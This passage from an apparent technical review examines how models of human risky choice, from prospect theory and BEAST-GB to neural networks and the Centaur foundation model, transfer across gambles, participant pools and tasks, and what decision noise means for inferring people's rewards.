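The black boxes' poor transfer does not seem to come mainly from overfitting to the quirks of one group of people. Andrews and colleagues checked this with the 30-country study, in which 29 samples cover the same 28 gambles and the other covers 24 of them. In transfers between these countries, the theories and the black boxes had indistinguishable transfer errors, and their shortfalls were much closer together than before. If overfitting to one group were the main problem, the black boxes should have transferred poorly here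 too.

They then divided the same data by gamble instead of by country. Each of the 24 shared gambles became a separate sample, with answers from all the countries, so a model learned from one gamble and predicted another. The theories beat the black boxes by more than in the original comparison. Learning from a single gamble is very hard for a random forest, which can do little except repeat the average answer, but the theories also stayed ahead when the models learned from three or five gambles.

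Andrews and colleagues give an example of how models can mispredict for new groups and new gambles. Suppose one group values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility can match this with a suitably curved utility function, and a decision tree can match it by predicting $3 for everything. If a second group values the same gamble at $4, both models miss by $1. Suppose also that people place a value of $11 on a gamble with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10. Expected utility predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3, which is less than the gamble's lowest prize.

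The gambles alone, without people's answers, largely predict how the random forest will compare with cumulative prospect theory. The best single predictor was whether the larger prize varied in the training gambles. In three samples, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the probabilities changed. When the models learned from one of these samples, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of cumulative prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times for the other samples.

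This is partly reassuring for the networks fitted to choices13k. Their training problems vary both payoffs and probabilities, so a new gamble of the same kind will usually closely resemble some of them. But a choice between two gambles that each have many payoffs won't closely resemble any of them, because one gamble in every choices13k problem had at most two payoffs. New experiments can also differ in how much decision noise they produce, which makes it harder to apply a network fitted to online data to laboratory data, or vice versa.

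### Adding theory to machine learning

Andrews and colleagues left models that combine theory with machine learning to future work. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known one for risky choice, BEAST-GB, which feeds the BEAST theory into boosted decision trees. The model won the 2018 choice prediction contest, which a 2019 version of the paper describes in detail.

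Teams could learn from 210 choice problems and had to predict the choice shares in 60 more, which the organisers published only after the deadline. The organisers received 20 models, 19 of which used some behavioural theory. They scored each model by its equivalent number of observations, roughly the number of people you would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person's choice as well as the model does. BEAST-GB came first with 23.7. A version of BEAST without machine learning came second with 22.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The model without any theory scored 15.2 and came 16th.

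BEAST-GB receives the theory as both BEAST's forecast of the choice share and 13 features that describe the separate tendencies behind that forecast, such as avoiding regret. Plonsky and colleagues found that removing either one made predictions worse. The quality of the theory also mattered. On the 48 test problems with stated odds and no feedback, BEAST had a mean squared error of 0.0100 alone and 0.0092 when a random forest used its forecast. The figures for a noisy version of cumulative prospect theory were 0.0198 and 0.0190, so the forest improved both forecasts slightly but did not close the gap between them.

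This ranking of the two theories depends on the test. Cumulative prospect theory tends to predict best on problems hand-designed by researchers, while BEAST matches or beats it on randomly drawn problems with new participants. An engineer should therefore choose the theory that has predicted best on the kind of question the system will be used on.

The contest tested the models on new gambles, but only ones from the same space of problems as the training gambles. In the 2025 paper, BEAST-GB predicted choices in two large datasets more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on extensive data. Plonsky and colleagues also report that it generalised to unseen experimental settings better than direct empirical generalisation, which carries observed behaviour over from one setting to another. This is encouraging evidence that a machine-learned model can work outside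 the experiments it was trained on, at least when it starts from a good theory.

However, BEAST-GB would be awkward to use for reward inference. An observer would have to enter candidate rewards as payoffs, and the output of decision trees changes in steps, so a small change in a candidate reward would either leave the predicted choice share unchanged or make it jump. An engineer could instead infer rewards with a theory whose predictions change smoothly, and use BEAST-GB to find the gambles that theory predicts badly.

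### Could the model have fitted anyone?

A model may fit people's answers because it describes people well, or because it is flexible enough to fit almost any answers. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, proposed measuring this flexibility separately, by fitting the model to synthetic data. They compare the result with the model's fit to real data, for which the usual measure is completeness:

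completeness = (E_base − E_model) / (E_base − E_best)

E_base is the error of a simple rule, E_model is the model's error, and E_best is the error of the best flexible method available. For certainty equivalents, the simple rule is that people value a gamble at its average payoff. If E_base is 100, E_best is 80 and E_model is 82, the model's completeness is 0.9.

Restrictiveness measures how much behaviour a model rules out. The researcher generates artificial people who satisfy a few minimal conditions, fits the model to their answers, and computes

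restrictiveness = average error of the model / average error of the simple rule

A model with restrictiveness near 0 can fit almost any of these artificial people, so its success with real people is weak evidence for its assumptions. A model with high restrictiveness and high completeness fits real people well but fits most of the artificial people poorly.

*Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) applies both measures to economic theories, language models and other learning methods. Its artificial people value a gamble between its lowest and highest prize, and never value it less when a prize or the chance of the larger prize goes up. The real data are 4,459 certainty equivalents from 179 people for 25 gambles.

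They gave cumulative prospect theory one number for the curvature of utility and two for the weighting function:

u(z) = z^α and w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

γ controls the shape of the weighting curve, and δ moves the whole curve up or down. With all three numbers free and 100 gambles to learn from, restrictiveness was only 0.12. Fixing δ at 1 raised it to 0.58 and hardly changed completeness. So the third number lets the theory describe many people who don't exist and adds almost nothing to its description of those who do.

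Fudenberg and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, write a program to predict certainty equivalents from the same data. In one set-up it wrote the program without running any code, and in the other it worked as an agent that could run code on the data for up to 20 rounds before submitting. Completeness was almost the same, at 0.988 without running code and 0.989 for the agent, but restrictiveness was much lower for the agent, at 0.025 compared with 0.33.

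The programs help explain the difference. Given the real answers, both set-ups always produced a formula with a utility function and a weighting function. Given artificial answers, the language model still produced such a formula 92% of the time when it couldn't run code, compared with only 10% for the agent. The agent seems to have used whatever form suited the data, while the other set-up mostly used familiar theory even where it didn't apply.

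Greater flexibility did not always improve the fit. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables of data, had a restrictiveness of 0.014 and served as the best flexible method in the completeness formula. AIDE, a system in which a language model searches for good machine-learning scripts, was also flexible, with a restrictiveness of 0.044, but its completeness was only 0.74.

The high completeness scores don't show how any method would handle a new gamble with real people, because every method received the average answer for each of the 25 gambles before predicting further answers about the same gambles. A table of those 25 averages would have done well on that test. The real data are also public, so the language model may have encountered them in training.

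Restrictiveness doesn't settle that question either. Cumulative prospect theory rules out little for gambles with two prizes, yet Andrews and colleagues found that it transfers well. Its few restrictions, such as using the same utility function for every gamble, seem to be the useful ones.

### The questions a value learner asks

Reward inference can require predictions about new gambles even when the observed choice looks familiar. If the observer enters candidate rewards as payoffs, each candidate produces a different gamble, and participants may never have faced most of those gambles.

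Suppose a concert ticket is worth either $40 or $4,000 to someone, and they choose it over a gamble. People would make this choice 60% of the time if the ticket were worth $40 and 99% of the time if it were worth $4,000, so the choice should favour the higher value by odds of 1.65 to 1. But a network trained only on smaller stakes might predict 50% for the $4,000 ticket. The choice would then count as evidence for the lower value, even though the network correctly predicted 60% for the $40 ticket.

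A simple theory is the safer observation model when the questions, or the rewards under consideration, go well beyond the training gambles. When the training gambles cover both, a learned model is worth using because it fits better. An engineer can check coverage from the gambles alone, before seeing any of the person's choices. Data from many varied experiments should help more than extra answers to the same questions, because it broadens coverage.

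Testing a model in changed conditions can also reveal some wrong rewards, as rearranging the shelves would in the cereal example. But a model can pass every test of this kind on a whole class of gambles without revealing the person's utilities. In the prospect-theory formula above, the certainty equivalent of a chance p of winning z, and otherwise nothing, is

z × w(p)^(1/α)

Only the combination w(p)^(1/α) affects the answer. If someone values a 60% chance of any prize at half the prize, the weight w(p) could be 0.60 with an α of 0.74, or 0.50 with an α of 1. Both pairs of values make the same predictions for every prize and every group of people who answer this way. Gambles in which both prizes are above zero can separate α from the weight, so an experimenter who wants to recover values should include them.

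## Does the fitted noise belong to people or to the experiment?

Studies differ in their settings as well as in their gambles and participants, including where people sit, what they earn and how much attention they pay. Thomas and colleagues tested how much the setting matters by comparing choices13k with data from the 2015 forecasting contest. The gambles in both follow the same rules, but the contest's 446 participants were students in laboratories at two Israeli universities. Each made 25 choices on each of 30 problems and earned 45 shekels on average, about $12 at the time, whereas the online workers in choices13k played for much smaller sums.

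### Moving a network between the laboratory and the web

Thomas and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on each dataset and tested them on held-out problems from both, as well as on new problems from the 2018 contest, which used students at the same two universities. The table gives the mean squared errors multiplied by 100, so 0.53 means 0.0053.

| Model | Trained on | 2015 laboratory test | Online test | 2018 laboratory test |
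|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Laboratory | 0.98 | 2.53 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | Laboratory | 1.10 | 1.76 | 1.62 |
| Network pre-trained on BEAST | Laboratory | 0.53 | 2.77 | 0.64 |
| Random forest | Online | 1.44 | 1.03 | 1.70 |
| Network pre-trained on BEAST | Online | 1.38 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| Network without pre-training | Online | 1.94 | 1.30 | 2.38 |
| Context-dependent network | Online | 2.01 | 1.33 | 2.24 |

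The laboratory-trained network is typically off by 7 percentage points on laboratory choices and by 17 points on online ones. Its online error of 2.77 is larger than the 2.56 that Hong and colleagues found for expected value with noise, though they used a slightly different selection of problems. The network predicted the new problems of 2018 almost as well as those of 2015, so new gambles don't explain the failure. The online-trained network without pre-training also did worse on data from the other setting, with an error of 1.94 on the 2015 laboratory test compared with 1.30 on the online test.

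Overfitting by neural networks doesn't explain it either, because BEAST has only six adjustable settings and its error also more than doubled online. Pre-training on BEAST cut the online network's error on laboratory choices from 1.94 to 1.38. But Erev and colleagues had chosen BEAST's settings to fit the 2015 laboratory data, so pre-training had already given the network some information about those students.

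Thomas and colleagues didn't test the mixture of theories, and they leave open whether models with more theory built in would transfer better. The replication by Peterson and colleagues with 1,000 new problems can't settle the question, because its participants came from Prolific, another online marketplace.

### Why online shares lie closer to one half

Because the two studies have few problems in common, Thomas and colleagues compared the predictions of a laboratory-trained network and an online-trained network on the same problems, rather than comparing the choice shares directly. They then looked for features of the gambles that explained the differences. In a linear regression, the payoffs and probabilities alone explained 12% of the variation in these differences. Adding simple comparisons, such as the difference in average payoff, raised this to 49%, and adding features from psychology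 raised it to 58%.

The most useful features all measure how much better one gamble is than the other. When one gamble was clearly better, the online network predicted shares closer to 50% than the laboratory network did. People's actual choices differ in the same way, most visibly when one gamble stochastically dominates the other, which happens in 16% of the choices13k problems. In these problems, 95% of the shares choosing the better gamble lay between 84% and 100% in the laboratory, and between 62% and 97% online.

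A taste for less money is not a plausible explanation, so Thomas and colleagues attributed the difference to decision noise. They took the laboratory network's prediction, converted it to log-odds L, and added two kinds of noise:

share = (1 − g) × 1 / (1 + exp(−f × L)) + g × ½

Here g is the proportion of participants who guess at random. The others choose as the students do, but with their log-odds multiplied by f, which pulls their choice probabilities towards 50% if f is below one. The best fit to the online data was g = 0.276 and f = 0.624. For example, if the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose a gamble, the noise model predicts that 76% will choose it online.

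Adjusting the laboratory network with g and f reduced its error on the online test from 2.77 to 1.53. This closes 84% of the gap to the network trained only on online choices, and 70% of the gap to the best online-trained network. Because g and f were estimated from online choices, the result was not predicted in advance, but two parameters can overfit thousands of problems only slightly. The same adjustment raised the error on the 2015 laboratory test from 0.53 to 1.43, as expected if the students' choices were less noisy than the online participants'.

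The fit is good evidence that the online shares are laboratory shares compressed toward 50%, but weaker evidence that 27.6% of the workers guessed. The shares would be the same as under guessing if 13.8% of people always took one gamble and another 13.8% always took the other. The 27.6% estimate also depends on the rest of the model. Seror's model, fitted to mostly the same data, gives more than half its weight to rules that ignore the gambles.

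Laboratory experiments don't necessarily show how people really choose, either. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which Mechanical Turk workers behaved much like laboratory participants but more variably, and a meta-analysis that reached a far more pessimistic conclusion about data from the site. They also cite evidence that laboratory participants often ignore instructions, and that online workers did better on one attention check. If a machine learns from someone shopping on their phone, that person may be more like an online worker than like the students in a laboratory.

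The choices13k team does not seem to have replied directly. Reichman and colleagues, who include three of its members, discussed data quality later in 2024 without mentioning the criticism. They note that choices13k has fewer responses per problem than the 2015 contest but covers far more problems, and they call the best balance an open question. More responses per problem would make each share more precise but would not remove the compression if the additional people were just as distracted.

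The BEAST-GB paper by Plonsky and colleagues, which shares four authors with the choices13k paper, comes closer to an answer because its model predicted choices in unseen settings well. But Plonsky and colleagues recommend relying on theory even when data are plentiful, and Thomas and colleagues concluded much the same.

### Reading an 80% share

If 80% of online participants choose gamble A over gamble B, the log-odds are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. An observer who assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 therefore concludes that A is worth 1.39 units more than B.

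An observer who accepts the noise model first removes the guesses, half of which went to A:

(0.80 − 0.138) / 0.724 = 0.914

The log-odds of 0.914 are 2.37. Dividing by 0.624 to undo the shrinkage gives 3.79, or a share of 98%. The inferred preference is now 2.7 times as strong, although the choices are the same. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Observed share | Observed log-odds | Log-odds without noise | Share without noise |
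|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.91 | 71% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.99 | 88% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 3.79 | 98% |
| 85% | 1.73 | 6.53 | 99.9% |
| 90% | 2.20 | No solution | No solution |

If shrinkage were the only noise, removing it would multiply every log-odds by 1.6, which only changes the unit of the reward. Removing the guesses can change decisions, because it stretches strong preferences more than weak ones. Suppose people choose apples over pears 60% of the time and pears over plums 80% of the time. The correction moves the value of pears from 77% to 81% of the way from plums to apples. Now suppose a machine must choose between pears for certain and a gamble that gives apples with a 79% chance and plums otherwise. It would take the gamble if it used the uncorrected rewards and the pears if it used the corrected ones.

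The correction fails for shares above 86%. Even if everyone who paid attention chose A, half of the guessers would choose B, so the noise model can't predict a share above 1 − 0.138 = 0.862. Some observed shares exceed this limit, including some of up to 97% for dominating gambles. Chance can push a share somewhat above its expected value when only about 17 people answer a question, but an observer who treated such a share as the true choice probability would find no finite reward that explains it. A fitting program would keep raising the value of A until something else, such as the prior, stopped it.

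Shares just below the limit are also hard to use. With 17 people making five choices each, the standard error of an 80% share is at least 4 percentage points. The corrected log-odds are 2.9 for a share of 76% and 5.5 for 84%, so sampling error can nearly double the inferred strength of preference.

The limit suggests that the proportion of people guessing is not constant. Participants probably guess less when one gamble is obviously better. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found that when a problem was repeated in the choices13k experiment, participants contradicted themselves between 16% and nearly 30% of the time, depending on how hard the two gambles were to compare. BEAST already reduces its random error when one gamble dominates. An observation model that did the same could explain shares above 86%, but researchers would have to learn both the average noise level and how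 the noise varies with the problem.

### Wavering and disagreement

So far the 80% has stood for a typical person, but a choice share describes a group. Everyone could be wavering and picking A four times out of five, or four fifths of people could always pick A while the rest always pick B. A machine can give everyone A in the first case, but in the second that would give a fifth of people the wrong thing every time.

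Treating disagreement as noise also makes it harder to learn what an individual wants. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, 20% prefer B, and everyone picks their preferred option 98% of the time. A newcomer picks B. The odds that this person prefers B are

(0.20 × 0.98) / (0.80 × 0.02) = 12 to 1

Now suppose the observer knows how many people prefer each option but has taken the noise level from the crowd's 80% share, and so expects people to pick their preferred option only 80% of the time. The odds that the newcomer prefers the option they picked are then (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.80 × 0.20), or exactly even. The observer concludes that the choice is as likely to be a mistake as a real preference, even though it was fairly clear evidence of what the newcomer prefers.

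Thomas and colleagues worked only with choice shares, and they point out that individual choices would allow researchers to measure differences between people. The choices13k experiment does contain some of this information, since each participant made five choices on each problem. If everyone picks A 80% of the time, independently on each trial, then only

0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ = 0.33

or a third of participants, will make the same choice all five times. If the 80% comes entirely from disagreement between people with firm preferences, all of them will.

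Part of what a crowd-level model treats as noise seems to be stable differences between people, and the rest seems to be people wavering. The self-contradiction rates, read as the chance that two choices by the same person on the same problem differ, run from 16% to nearly 30%. If people only wavered, each choosing an option with the same probability s, this chance would be 2 × s × (1 − s), where s is also the share of choices that went to that option. Averaged over choices13k, that comes to about 40%, judging by how widely the shares are spread. If people only disagreed with each other and never changed their own choices, the chance would be zero. The actual rates lie between these two values.

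This estimate probably exaggerates how firm people's preferences are, because the five repetitions came in direct succession. Someone who has clicked on A may click on it four more times to save effort. A participant who guesses once per problem and repeats the guess looks just like someone with firm preferences. If the guesses vary from problem to problem, that participant also passes the check for always choosing the same side of the screen. Feedback can make preferences look less firm than they are, since a participant may switch from A to B in response to a bad result.

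Even without these complications, five choices reveal little about how strong one person's preference is. Someone who picks A 80% of the time will pick it five times in a row with a probability of 0.33, so that result is only about three times as likely from someone who always picks A. Repeating the choice also cannot distinguish a preference from a mistake that the participant makes in the same way each time.

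People are less likely to copy their earlier answers if the questions are repeated on another occasion. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), the same people chose one lottery from each of the same 91 pairs in two sessions. The majority's choice changed for only 4 pairs, in which the two lotteries had similar expected values, but individuals often switched. If people differed only in their fixed preferences, the same individuals would have made up the minority both times. So individuals do waver, and the share of people choosing each lottery can stay stable even when many of them switch.

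Some of this inconsistency seems to come from within the person. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, tested whether people contradict themselves because the questions come in a different order the second time. In two experiments that controlled the order, it made no difference to consistency. People became more consistent as they repeated the choices, but they didn't choose the option with the higher average payoff more often. An observer who treats growing consistency as a sign of fewer mistakes may therefore be wrong, because the person may just be settling into a habit.

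People may also switch because they like both options equally, in which case an even split between the two reflects their values accurately and isn't an error. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) examined this possibility in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*. They showed 308 people 15 sets of lotteries five times each without feedback, and let them avoid choosing at a cost.

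Wavering also limits what a model fitted to an individual can achieve. *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) reports that models of choices between described gambles match people's choices more often than people's own repeated choices match each other. This can happen without the models having fitted noise. If someone picks A 80% of the time, a model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time, while two of the person's own choices match only 68% of the time. More worryingly, the paper also reports that these models predicted poorly when the same participants returned for another session, so some of what the models had learned about a person apparently applied only to the original session.

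### Careful and careless people

An engineer who applies one group's noise level to another group will misjudge how strongly the second group wants things. The direction of the error depends on which group is more careful and on whether the observer sees many choices or only one.

Suppose the engineer fits the noise to online workers and applies it to someone as careful as the laboratory students. This person prefers A by 1.39 units and so picks it 80% of the time. The observer attributes much of the remaining 20% to guessing and infers a preference of 3.79 units. If the noise is fitted to the laboratory students and the person is as distracted as the online workers, the error is reversed. This person prefers A by 3.79 units but still picks it only 80% of the time, so the observer infers a preference of 1.39 units.

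An observer who assumes too much noise learns too little from a single choice. Suppose a person prefers either A or B by 3.79 units, and the observer sees them choose A once. Assuming laboratory noise, that choice is 44 times as likely if they prefer A as if they prefer B, compared with only 4 times as likely assuming online noise.

| Noise comes from | Person observed | Preference inferred from many choices | Evidence from one choice |
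|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | Careful | Too strong (3.79 instead of 1.39) | Too weak (4 to 1 instead of 44 to 1) |
| Laboratory students | Careless | Too weak (1.39 instead of 3.79) | Too strong (44 to 1 instead of 4 to 1) |

These errors don't change which option the observer infers the person prefers, because the noise model treats A and B alike. They matter when a machine has to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Suppose two flatmates disagree about the heating and have equally strong preferences, of 3.79 units each. The careful one chooses their preferred setting 98% of the time and the distracted one 80% of the time. A machine that assumes laboratory noise for both will estimate that the careful flatmate cares 2.7 times as much as the distracted one. If it assumes online noise for both, it will estimate the distracted flatmate's preference correctly, but no finite strength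 will fit the careful flatmate's 98%, which is above the limit under online noise.

An engineer could try to avoid this by measuring each person's noise, for example with a few dominated gambles, where the right answer is known. That works only if people who are careless about gambles are also careless elsewhere. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) tested this on 1,055 people who had made risky choices in an experiment and whose everyday purchases were also on record. It scored how closely each person's choices matched those of someone maximising a stable utility function, and found no correlation between the scores for gambles and the scores for shopping. The measure may be too coarse to detect a weak correlation, since purchase records tend to score close to the maximum. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that people who choose carefully between gambles will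 shop as carefully, so the engineer has to estimate the noise level from the kind of choice the machine will observe.

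## Do the models carry over to decisions other than gambles?

Few of the choices that a machine could learn from are gambles with stated odds. Shoppers choose between cereals without knowing how likely they are to regret their choice, and patients choose treatments after reading a leaflet. An engineer who wants to apply a model of risky choice to such cases can reuse its fitted numbers, its formula, or only the method used to build it. The boldest option is to reuse the numbers, for example by applying the probability weights learned from choices13k, unchanged, to a patient who reads about a 5% risk. A more cautious engineer would keep the formula but refit its numbers to patients' choices. Reusing only the method means running another large experiment and training a new network on the results.

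Refitting a formula or training a new network can show that people's errors in a new domain follow a learnable pattern, but both require data on choices in that domain. An engineer without such data needs the parameters fitted to gambles to carry over.

### Games between two people

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, reused the method. They had a computer generate 2,416 games, counting each game once for each player's role, and collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in the United States. In each game, two players pick one of two options without seeing the other's pick, and the combination determines how many points both receive. Participants saw games like this one:

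| | The other picks C | The other picks D |
|---|---|---|
| You pick A | You get 17, the other gets 20 | You get 30, the other gets 7 |
| You pick B | You get 34, the other gets 2 | You get 15, the other gets 2 |

For either player, this is a gamble whose odds they have to guess. Someone who treats C and D as equally likely expects 23.5 points from A and 24.5 from B, and so is almost indifferent. Someone who also looks at the other player's points will notice that C never gives that player fewer points than D. They will then expect C, in which case B gives them twice as many points as A. Game theorists call these level-1 and level-2 thinking.

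The theories that Zhu and colleagues tested weight each payoff by the player's beliefs about what the other player will choose, and they allow for risk aversion. They then turn the result into a choice probability with the formula for noisy rationality, writing η in place of β. The formula for gambles therefore carries over once beliefs about the other player are added, but all its parameters were fitted to the new data, and the study used nothing fitted to choices13k.

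The researchers trained a neural network directly on the games and used its accuracy as the benchmark. They scored each theory by its completeness, here the fraction of the network's improvement over random guessing that the theory achieves. Nash equilibrium, the classical theory that each player's choice is the best response to the other's, reached 22%. Level-1 thinking with noise and risk aversion reached 82%. The researchers then used small networks to set, for each game, the depth of reasoning, the player's noise and the noise the player expects from the opponent, which raised completeness to 97%. When they fixed everyone at level 2 and let both kinds of noise vary, completeness was still 96%.

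Most of what the older theories missed was therefore a change in noise from game to game. Zhu and colleagues attribute this change to complexity, which they measured with an index built from features such as the number of reasoning steps a game requires and how hard its trade-offs are. In games that scored high on the index, people's choices responded less to differences in expected payoff. An observer who ignores this will underestimate how much people care about payoffs in complex games. Suppose η is 0.2 in a simple game and 0.1 in a complex one, and one option is worth 10 points more to a player than the other. The player picks the better option 88% of the time in the simple game and 73% in the complex one. An observer who assumes η is 0.2 in both will infer a difference of only 5 points in the complex game.

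An observer also has to know what the player expected. Suppose someone picks A in the game above, and the observer wonders whether they care only about their own points or count the other player's points equally. With η = 0.1, a generous player is 1.6 times as likely as a selfish one to pick A if both types think at level 1, and 3.4 times as likely if both types are sure the other player will pick C. The choice is stronger evidence of generosity in the second case because a selfish player expects to give up more points by picking A. Neither problem arises in choices13k, where the odds usually appear on the screen and the choice affects nobody else.

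The network was scored on games held back from training, which were generated by the same computer program as the training games. Zhu and colleagues' follow-up, with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, tested the complexity index but not the network. In more complex games, people again responded less to expected payoffs, took longer (a correlation of 0.23) and were less certain of their choices (0.24). The index therefore works on new games of the same kind, though it explains only a small part of the differences in time and certainty. All of these games had at least one equilibrium in which neither player needs to randomise, which excludes games like matching pennies.

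### Lotteries described in words

*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) comes closer to testing whether fitted parameters carry over, because one of its models was trained on choices13k before it was trained on the new task. The study used 1,000 pairs of lotteries that a language model had described without numbers. About 31 people chose between the lotteries in each pair, and their bonus depended on the underlying payoffs.

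In one pair, the first option paid 1 for certain, and the second paid 5 with a probability of 23% and 2 otherwise. Anyone who saw these numbers should take the second. But in the description, the first option was praised for its consistency, though it offered no surprisingly high rewards, and the second was recommended to risk-takers hoping for a larger gain. A cautious reader could sensibly choose the first. Marantz and Plonsky note that almost any choice between such descriptions may be rational. Choosing a dominated gamble is the clearest sign of error in numerical problems, but it doesn't identify a mistake when the person can't see that the gamble is dominated.

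The study compared four ways to predict the choices with language models. The first was to fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on the new data. The second was to convert the descriptions into lists of numbers for a smaller model to learn from. The third was to have a language model play the participant, and the fourth was to have one judge which option each of the tendencies in BEAST would favour. The table shows results for 100 pairs held back from training. The first three rows are fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI.

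| Approach | Mean squared error | Majority choice predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the descriptions | 0.0121 | 87% |
| Fine-tuning on numerical human choices as well | 0.0110 | 88% |
| Fine-tuning on BEAST's predictions as well | 0.0123 | 85% |
| Small network using converted text | 0.0138 | 89% |
| Language model as participant | 0.0170 | 87% |
| Language model as participant, with personalities based on BEAST | 0.0220 | 81% |
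| BEAST's tendencies extracted from the text | 0.0395 | 73% |

Pre-training on 20,000 artificial problems labelled by BEAST made the error very slightly larger. With numerical gambles, the same kind of pre-training helped most when there were only a few hundred problems with human data. Here there were only 900, so an abundance of human data doesn't explain why it didn't help. GPT-4o may already have encoded enough about people's attitudes to risk that a theory of numerical gambles had little to add.

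Training on 935 real problems from choices13k did reduce the error, and Marantz and Plonsky suggest that choices between numbers and choices between descriptions have something in common. But the improvement is small for a test of 100 pairs and could be partly luck. The model had also trained on the descriptions, so the result shows that choices13k is a useful starting point for learning to predict choices between them. It doesn't show that a model fitted to choices13k alone could predict those choices.

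The fine-tuned model had its clearest advantage on pairs where more than 80% or fewer than 20% of people chose the first option. Its error on those pairs was 0.0066, about half that of the small network using converted text, while the two models performed equally well on the other pairs. Extreme choice percentages are important for reward inference because they are the strongest evidence of a preference.

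The weak results with BEAST are discouraging for the idea of translating a description into numbers and then applying a theory of gambles, although this study didn't quite test that idea. The language model identified which option looked better in the worst case, for example, but never estimated the payoffs and probabilities that a reader would imagine. An engineer could ask for those estimates and enter them into prospect theory. The inferred reward would then depend on whether the language model's odds match those imagined by the person who made the choice.

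### Centaur's tests on unfamiliar experiments

The broadest attempt to reuse fitted numbers is Centaur, the simulator that an engineer might prompt to act on a stated goal. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) added new weights to Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, equal to 0.15% of the original ones. They trained the new weights on text descriptions of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The experiments include choices13k but also cover memory, learning and planning.

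The model's score is its negative log-likelihood, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's response. Lower is better, and a model that gives two options equal chances scores 0.69. The first row of the table covers new participants in experiments from the training data, and the other rows cover new experiments.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the added training | Specialised model |
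|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

With new participants, Centaur beat the specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. One test changed the cover story of a task where people plan two steps ahead, replacing spaceships looking for treasure with magic carpets. Another added a third option to a task where people learn which of two options pays better.

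The specialised models also reused parameters that Binz and colleagues had fitted to the most similar training experiment. With a new story, the specialised model still predicted better than the original Llama. With a third option, it scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 from giving each option a probability of one third. Simple theories had done well when moved between sets of lotteries, but here a simple model lost most of its predictive value after a modest change to the task.

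The logic questions came from a law school admission test, and the training data contained no logical reasoning. Centaur did clearly better than Llama. But if the questions kept that test's usual five answer options, giving every answer the same probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on six more tasks absent from its training data, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur predicted people's behavior better than the original Llama did in five of them. In the sixth, which required a long sequence of decisions, the difference could have been due to chance.

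These are real tests of Centaur's fitted parameters, since nobody refitted the model to the new experiments. They can't show whether what it learned from gambles carried over to other decisions, because it was trained on gambles and many other tasks together. To find out, researchers could train a version on gambles alone and test it on the other tasks.

### What Centaur's predictions depend on

Part of Centaur's advantage comes from using everything a participant has done so far. For choices13k and an experiment on choices over time, Binz and colleagues estimated the best score a model could get from the problem alone. Centaur exceeded this ceiling in both. When it predicted each choice without the earlier ones, it only matched the specialised models, and they all scored roughly half the ceiling. So for gambles, the broad training brought no clear gain over a specialised model except through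 the participant's history.

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested Centaur across tasks. It outperformed specialised models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some tasks without the choice history. Liu and Ding similarly found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when instructions were missing or misleading.

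Using past choices is legitimate when the aim is prediction, but it can hide evidence about values. Suppose a shopper buys oats ten weeks in a row, and an observer is deciding whether the shopper prefers oats to wheat by half a unit or wheat to oats by the same amount. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, each purchase counts separately, and the odds reach 148 to 1 in favour of oats. A second observer, whose model attributes every purchase after the first to repetition whatever the shopper prefers, counts only the first purchase, so the odds stay at 1.6 to 1. The second observer is right if the shopper buys out of habit rather than because they like oats, but correctly predicting the eleventh purchase doesn't show which explanation is true.

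Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguished predicting someone's next choice from generating a whole series of choices. A rule that repeats the last choice can predict well because people often repeat themselves, but it never adapts when it generates its own choices. In one of their tasks, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted the next choice better than the original Llama, but adapted less when it generated its own choices, and in some runs it never switched. A simple learning formula produced the choices Centaur had to predict in this task, so the result doesn't compare Centaur directly with people.

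Their next test used human data from a task in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but it did not show the human pattern when it played the task itself. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play this task, and found that it earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two results conflict on exploration but not on points, since two players can earn the same total in different ways.

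The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which wasn't in Centaur's training data. Participants use feedback to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and have to notice when the rule changes. A model with four adjustable parameters predicted people's choices better than Centaur and behaved more like them. Centaur stuck to old rules too long and abandoned correct ones too often.

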